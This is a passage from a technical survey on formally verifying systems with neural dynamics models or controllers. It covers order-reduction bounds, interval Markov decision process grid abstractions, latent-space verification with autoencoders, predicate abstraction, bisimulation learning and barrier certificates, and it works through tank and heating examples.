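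Moving one action past n others changes the final state by at most ε · (1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), if each of these actions multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. This is the same sum as for an approximate symmetry. The algorithm follows one sequence from each group of ε-equivalent ones and surrounds each of its states with a ball large enough to contain the states that the other sequences reach. It also covers all starting states within a chosen distance of the one it uses.

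One test models a building with three heated rooms. In each round, the three room controllers decide in any order whether to switch their heaters on or off. A little time passes with each decision, so the order slightly affects the temperatures. After all three decisions, heat flows between the rooms for a longer period. Any two decisions in different rooms are ε-independent with ε = 0.6, but the heat flow is not independent of any decision, so the algorithm can't move decisions from one round to another.

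Three decisions have six possible orders, so eight rounds have 6⁸ = 1,679,616 sequences. The algorithm took a millisecond to cover them all with one sequence of 32 actions, while simulating every sequence from a single starting state took 434 seconds. The computed range also showed that the temperature of the plotted room stays within its limits.

This result depends a lot on the system's dynamics. If we apply the algorithm's formula to a starting ball of radius 2, the three decisions enlarge it to about 3.7, and the flow, which roughly halves all differences, then shrinks it to about 1.9. The following rounds repeat this pattern, so the radius doesn't grow over time. In a system that stretches differences at every step, the ball could soon contain bad states. The baseline is also the simplest possible, because it simulates every sequence separately.

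The savings were smaller in another test, with a platoon of four cars that accelerate, brake or cruise. The algorithm explored 7,986 sequences in 62 milliseconds, while simulating every sequence from one starting state took 6.2 seconds.

### The same bound for a neural network

All the actions in these tests are linear functions plus a constant, which makes ε easy to compute. In the heating example, changing the order of two decisions changes at most two heater settings, and a short calculation with one matrix bounds the effect at 0.6. A neural transition function needs several certified facts instead:

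- **A region that the runs never leave,** or at least a computed reachable set for the number of steps in question. Without one, ε would have to hold for every possible input and could be enormous.
- **A value of ε for each pair of actions.** This is a bound on the distance between f(f(x, a), b) and f(f(x, b), a) for all x in the region, so the query contains four copies of the network. With two hidden layers of 64 units, it has 512 ReLU phases.
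- **A Lipschitz constant for each action on the region.** As with symmetry, a loose one makes the result useless after a few steps.

The method also assumes that every action has a single outcome, which rules out models that draw part of the next state at random, as DreamerV3 does.

With ten robots and five moves each, the verifier would have to answer 1,125 queries, one for each pair of moves by different robots. Each query covers two steps, which today's verifiers can handle for small networks. Nobody seems to have published such a bound for a neural transition function, and Fan and colleagues did not test any such functions. They suggest relaxing the definition so that actions have to commute approximately in only part of the state space. This would suit ReLU networks, which are linear wherever no unit changes phase.

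A checker such as SPIN can find independent actions in an ordinary program by analyzing its code. Zheng and Zhang (2020), in *Local State Space Analysis to Assist Partial Order Reduction*, note that computing the exact dependencies may be as hard as verifying the whole system. They instead build a small model of each process, add the changes that other processes can make to shared variables, and check in that model whether two actions give the same result in either order. Their method finds more independent actions than analyzing the code does, but it needs separate processes that share only some of their variables. A single dense network that predicts the positions of all ten robots has no such division, and ordinary training isn't known to produce one.

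A designer can build the division in by giving each robot its own network, which reads only the states of that robot and its neighbours. If two robots are not neighbours, neither network reads anything that the other changes. Their moves give the same result in either order, even in floating-point arithmetic, so ε = 0 without any queries. If the robots' neighbours depend on their positions, the checker also has to confirm that neither move changes who is a neighbour of whom. This kind of model can't represent direct effects between robots that are not neighbours, such as a shared power supply that slows all of them when one accelerates.

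## Can abstraction supply the structure that a learned model lacks?

If a verifier can replace a network with a finite graph that includes every run the network can produce, it doesn't have to find separate modules or exact symmetries inside the network. Such a graph exists for any network, because building it takes only bounds on the network's outputs. Explicit search then works on the graph as it would on a protocol. However, the graph may be far too large to build, and it may contain many runs that the network can't produce.

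### From a network to a graph

The four-cell grid for the water tank was a small graph of this kind. A program bounds the network's outputs for each cell and permitted action, then adds a transition to every cell the bounds touch. Loose bounds can't make a safety proof wrong, because the abstraction stays sound. But they add transitions the network never makes, and some of these can form loops.

If a tank loses 60% of its water at every step, a trained network might compute the next level from the current level x as max(0, x) − max(0, 0.6x), which equals 0.4x. To prove that the level always falls below 0.5, we divide the levels into two cells, one below 0.5 and one from 0.5 to 1. From the upper cell, the next level lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so every run leaves that cell after one step.

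Interval arithmetic bounds the two units separately. In the upper cell, the first unit lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0.3 and 0.6, so the computed difference lies between −0.1 and 0.7. This range intersects the upper cell, so the abstraction gives that cell a transition to itself. A run in the graph can follow that loop forever, so the proof fails.

Splitting the upper cell in two removes the loop:

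| Cell | Computed bounds on the next level | Cells that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (before the split) | −0.1 to 0.7 | below 0.5, itself |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.45 | below 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.55 | below 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 |

The graph now shows that the level falls below 0.5 within two steps. Bounds that track x would also work without a split, because they give 0.4x exactly.

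Loops can also appear when the bounds are exact. If the tank loses only 10% per step, one step from the upper cell leads to levels between 0.45 and 0.9, so the cell has a transition to itself even though every real run leaves it within seven steps. To remove all the loops, each cell must be so narrow that one step carries every state out of it. This takes at least 7 cells between 0.5 and 1, or at least 69 if the tank loses 1% per step.

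A loop among good cells doesn't affect a safety proof, which only has to show that no path leads to a bad cell. But many tasks require the system to reach a goal while avoiding bad states on the way (a reach-avoid property). For these, a single spurious loop outside the goal can prevent the proof.

### Ranges of probabilities

Learned models often include random noise to represent what they can't predict. If the noise has a normal distribution, any cell can follow any other, so a graph showing only which transitions are possible would prove nothing. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, build an interval Markov decision process (IMDP) instead. For each cell, action and next cell, it records the lowest and highest probability of that transition, because the probability depends on where in the cell the system is.

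Suppose the tank losing 60% per step also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. From the upper cell, the network predicts a level between 0.2 and 0.4, so the chance of staying in the upper cell is between 0.1% and 16%. With the looser bounds of −0.1 to 0.7, that chance is between 0% and 98%. The tight range implies that the chance of staying for ten steps in a row is at most about one in a hundred million, while the loose range implies only that it is at most 78%.

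In the models that Adams and colleagues consider, each action has its own network, and a controller chooses among the actions. Their tool bounds each network once per cell with linear functions. Evaluating these functions at the cell's corners gives a box that contains every predicted next state from that cell. The chance of landing in a given target cell is highest when the prediction is the point in the box closest to the target's centre, and lowest when it is the farthest point. The tool can therefore compute the range of each transition probability from a formula, without solving an optimisation problem for every pair of cells.

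The tool next looks for the actions that give the best chance of satisfying the property, assuming that the true probabilities are the worst ones within their ranges. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the chance of success from each starting cell. If the bounds are far apart, the tool refines the grid. It scores each cell by multiplying the gap between its bounds by the total width of the probability ranges on transitions into the cell, then splits the highest-scoring cells, each along the dimension that the network stretches most.

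| System | Actions | Network for each action | Cells at the end | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 4 | 3 layers of 20 units | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Car with position and heading | 7 | 4 layers of 50 units | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Five state variables | 3 | 5 layers of 100 units | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

The tool ran on a laptop. In the car test, the car has to get past an obstacle and reach a target area. Refinement concentrated the small cells around the corners of the obstacle, so the final grid had about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid of the smallest cells. For the system with five variables, the tool found large regions where success is almost certain and others where failure is almost certain.

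The networks in these tests are larger than most that exact methods have unrolled over several steps. The number of state variables limits the method more than network size does. A uniform grid of 15,000 cells over five variables has fewer than seven intervals per variable. With ten variables and the same spacing, it would have 225 million cells. Building the abstraction took an hour and a half of the two hours, so most of the time went into computing the transitions rather than searching them.

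### Storing less than every pair

An IMDP may need a lower and an upper bound on the transition probability for every pair of cells and every action. For a grid with 192,000 cells and two actions, that is up to about 147 billion numbers. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2025) reduces this by storing separate probability ranges for each state variable, which requires the noise in different variables to be independent. For a four-variable system of that size, the method stores about 64 million numbers.

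Separate ranges can also give tighter results. Suppose two tanks with independent noise each have a 40% to 60% chance of ending up less than half full. The chance that both end up in the same half is then at most 52%. An ordinary IMDP multiplies the ranges, which gives each of the four combinations a probability between 16% and 36%. These ranges allow a 36% chance that both tanks are low and a 32% chance that both are high, a total of 68%. The method of Mathiesen and colleagues, which keeps the ranges separate, gives 60%. This is still above 52% because the method lets the second tank's probability depend on what happened to the first.

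One of their tests was a neural model of a pole on a cart, which should stay within a safe region. They compared their method with that of Adams and colleagues on the same grid of 192,000 cells:

| | Range for every pair of cells | Separate ranges for each variable |
|---|---|---|
| Building the abstraction | 42,326 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Computing the chance of success | 4 seconds | 551 seconds |
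| Memory | 1,591 MB | 611 MB |
| Average guaranteed chance of staying safe | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The new method was more than 50 times faster overall, but its guarantee was nearly useless when averaged over the starting cells. The average lower bound on the probability of staying safe was 0.4%, and the upper bound was 76 percentage points higher. The guarantee did improve by 41 percentage points for at least one cell.

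The number of variables alone doesn't explain this. The same method guaranteed an average chance of about 95% for two linear systems with six and seven variables, although the check for the larger one took almost four hours. The pole is probably harder because it is unstable, so a set of next states that is slightly too wide soon includes some from which the pole falls. The cells are also fairly coarse, with about 21 intervals per variable. Mathiesen and colleagues note that their method needs a regular grid, so it can't yet use smaller cells only where they matter, as the refinement by Adams and colleagues does.

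### Compressing 26 numbers to two

If a grid can handle only a few variables, one solution is to reduce the number of variables first. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, tried this on a robot that moves in a plane and has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot's neural controller receives the direction to the goal and 24 distance readings from a laser sensor. The full state has 26 numbers, two for the robot's position and 24 for the readings. Dividing the range of each number into just ten intervals would give 10²⁶ cells.

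The method trains an encoder, a network that compresses the 26 numbers to two, and puts the grid on those two. Such compression can fail in two ways.

The first is that states with the same code may have different futures. Reed and colleagues give a small example in which the state (x, y) moves to (x + y, 0.1x − y) and the encoder keeps only z = x + y. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but the next z is 1.1 for the first and 0 for the second. Each z therefore has a set of possible next values in the latent dynamics, and the abstraction has to include all of them.

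The second is that the encoder may map a good state and a bad state to the same code. The method treats a latent cell as unsafe if any unsafe state might map to it, and as part of the goal only if no state outside the goal might. To find the image of a region, it encodes 500,000 sample points, takes the smallest convex shape that contains the results, and enlarges it by a margin. This requires an encoder whose outputs are convex functions of its inputs and whose activation functions are strictly increasing. ReLU is not strictly increasing because it maps all negative numbers to 0, so it can give widely separated states the same code.

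They also learn the latent dynamics from data, using a Gaussian process. This statistical model predicts a function's value at a new point from its values at known points, with an error margin that grows where data are scarce. An additional input represents the information that the encoder discards. When this input varies over its whole range, the predictions cover the set of possible next codes. The Gaussian process uses neural networks to measure how similar two points are, but the method doesn't verify an existing neural dynamics model.

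| System | Average time to build the abstraction | Share of the latent space verified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables reduced to 2 | 495 seconds | almost 100% |
| 6 variables reduced to 2 | 1,817 seconds | 100% |
| 6 variables reduced to 2, with an obstacle | 4,227 seconds | 47% |
| Robot, 26 variables reduced to 2 | 6,239 seconds | 48% |

Under the method's assumptions, the robot is guaranteed to reach the goal safely from every state that maps to the verified 48%. The other 52% includes states from which the robot crashes and states that the method can't decide. In the test with six variables and an obstacle, only about 40% of simulated runs from cells that the method had marked as failing hit the obstacle, because the method has to enlarge the obstacle in the latent space.

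With fixed obstacles and a fixed goal, the robot's position determines all 24 distance readings, so two numbers are enough to describe its 26-dimensional state. The experiment therefore shows that the method can remove redundant sensor data, but not that it could compress 26 variables that were all needed to describe the state. Removing redundancy is still useful, because cameras and laser sensors produce a lot of redundant data. A learned world model's latent state might be redundant in the same way, but this would have to be tested for each model.

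The test with three variables is different because all three affect the dynamics. It also gives a real example of spurious loops. The system always spirals in to the origin, which is the goal, but the proof failed when Reed and colleagues built a grid in the original space from data, because the slowly changing variables gave cells transitions to themselves. The two-variable encoding mixed slow and fast variables, so the states in every cell moved far enough to leave it. A grid in the original space also worked if it used the exact equations, which leave less uncertainty about the next state.

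Reed and colleagues report a confidence of at least 99.99%, which covers only the sampling step that maps regions into the latent space. The bounds on the dynamics rest on assumptions instead:

- The function from the current state to the next code is smooth enough for the Gaussian process's error formula to apply, or extremely close to a function that is.
- There are enough data to train the networks inside the Gaussian process accurately.
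- A bound is known on how fast the function can change.
- The full state is observable, and the data have no measurement noise.

The first assumption, in its simple form, fails for the robot because a distance reading jumps when the laser passes the edge of an obstacle. To handle this, the predicted set covers the whole gap between the two sides of a jump. This makes the set larger than necessary, and the undecided areas lie around these jumps.

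If the system to verify were itself a network, a verifier could bound it directly, without the smoothness assumptions. But each cell of the two-variable space would correspond to a large set of full states, and bounds that hold for the network on all of them might be very loose.

### Classes defined by conditions

A grid cuts every variable into intervals whether or not the cuts matter for the property. Predicate abstraction instead groups states by a few chosen conditions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes how Vinzent and colleagues applied predicate abstraction to neural policies, also called neural controllers, in 2022. Their method still uses a hand-written model of the environment.

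Suppose a neural policy controls the pump of the water tank, which raises the level by 0.2 per step. Levels of 0.75 or more are bad. The conditions "below 0.5" and "at least 0.75" split the levels into three classes. Standard predicate abstraction ignores the policy and allows every action, so it finds a path from the middle class to the bad one. Vinzent and colleagues add a transition only if the policy would choose that action in some state of the class. Here, a solver searches for a level between 0.5 and 0.75 at which the network turns the pump on. If there is none, the middle class never leads to the bad one and the tank is safe.

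Each such question concerns a single decision of the network, so no unrolling is needed. Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on AI planning problems with added safety conditions and actions with uncertain outcomes. According to Mazouni and colleagues, it did better than predicate abstraction without the policy and applied more widely than explicit enumeration or bounded model checking. Most of its optimisations work only for ReLU networks. The user also has to supply the conditions, which adds a lot of work.

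A CEGAR loop can look for missing conditions after a failed proof, but with a neural policy, an abstract path can be spurious for two reasons. Either no real run passes through the classes on that path, or a real run could do so only by taking an action that the policy would not choose. In the second case, the new condition must separate states in which the network acts differently, and the boundary between them may be complicated.

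With a learned dynamics model, each query would contain the dynamics network as well as the policy. Good conditions would also be harder to state, because the numbers in a latent state have no labelled meaning.

### Learning a partition and checking it

A solver can also check a partition that a program has guessed. *Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) does this for deterministic systems whose states are lists of integers. The method searches for a bisimulation, a partition in which all states of a class behave alike with respect to the property. A counterexample in the quotient of a bisimulation always corresponds to a real run, whereas a sound abstraction in general may contain spurious counterexamples.

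Their version ignores how many steps the system spends in a class. It requires that all states in a class eventually move to the same next class, or that all stay in their class forever. The method proves that they eventually move by finding a ranking function whose value falls at every step until the system leaves the class.

This removes the loop for the tank that loses 10% of its water per step, without needing narrow cells. If the tank's level is a 16-bit integer, the level can be the ranking function for the upper class. Two classes are enough whether the tank loses 10% or 1% per step.

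The program represents the partition as a decision tree with linear tests and gives each class a linear ranking function. An SMT solver chooses the numbers in these tests and functions to fit a sample of states. A second query then checks the tree and functions on the whole system. If it finds a state where they fail, the program adds that state to the sample and solves again, as in the training of neural certificates for circuits. If no tree of the current size fits the sample, the program adds a layer.

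Abate and colleagues tested the method on protocols that synchronise the clocks of several devices. They increased the number of states by dividing time into smaller steps, and compared the method with nuXmv, using both its IC3 and BDD algorithms. For the correct version of one protocol, they checked that the clocks always stay close together:

| States | IC3 | BDDs | Bisimulation learning |
|---|---|---|---|
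| 250 | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 2.5 million | over 500 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 250 million | over 500 seconds | 193 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

The learned quotient can also be used to answer other questions about the same conditions without more learning. For example, nuXmv could not decide within 500 seconds whether the clocks in the largest version keep synchronising for ever, but checking the quotient gave the answer.

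Smaller time steps suit the method because they add states without adding new kinds of behaviour, so the quotient stays small. None of the benchmarks has neural dynamics, but the second query contains only the one-step transition function, so in principle a solver could answer it for a small deterministic network. A model that draws part of its next state at random doesn't meet the method's conditions. A deterministic model may still have no small quotient if small differences between states change whether they eventually reach the goal. The solver also has to handle the network, the tree and the ranking functions together, and choose new parameters in every round.

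### Certificates instead of a finite model

Many researchers prefer to avoid building a finite model at all. They look for a proof certificate, a function whose properties imply that the system is safe. The usual one for safety is a barrier function B with three properties:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
- B(s) > 0 for every bad state s.
- If B(s) ≤ 0 and s′ can follow s, then B(s′) ≤ 0.

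The states with B(s) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. For a tank whose level starts at 0.3 and whose pump runs only when the level is below 0.5, B(s) = s − 0.7 is enough.

Some systems have a simple barrier function but no grid proof. For example, no finite collection of boxes is an invariant for the model that rotates a point by 45 degrees around the origin, so a grid proof fails however small the cells are. But rotation doesn't change x² + y², so if the point starts in the square where x and y are both between −1 and 1, B = x² + y² − 2 is a barrier function.

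For systems with noise, a stochastic barrier function gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. The function is never negative, is at least 1 in every bad state and at most η in every initial state, and its expected value rises by at most c per step. The probability of reaching a bad state within k steps is then at most η + c·k. With η = 0.01 and c = 0.002, the bound is 3% for ten steps and 21% for a hundred. Mathiesen and colleagues say that such functions tend to be more conservative than abstractions. One reason is that c has to cover the largest expected increase from any state in the region, even one the system rarely visits, while an abstraction has separate probabilities for each cell.

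Certificates also give less information than grids when a proof fails. Abate and colleagues point out that certificate-based methods don't produce a counterexample if the property is false. If training finds no barrier function, the system may be unsafe, or the chosen kind of function may have the wrong shape. A grid gives a path to examine, and the methods of Reed and of Adams mark each starting cell as safe, failing or undecided.

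The strongest objection to the claim that certificates avoid state explosion is that their third property must hold for every state with B(s) ≤ 0. If B and the dynamics are both networks, a verifier has to bound their combination over that whole region. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the region into pieces, much as a grid does. Unlike grid cells, the pieces can differ in size, and the verifier needs no transition table because it only has to show that B stays below 0 after one step. Where B is far below 0, large pieces may be enough. For a latent state of 512 numbers, they would have to be enough, because the verifier could split the ranges of only a few of those numbers.
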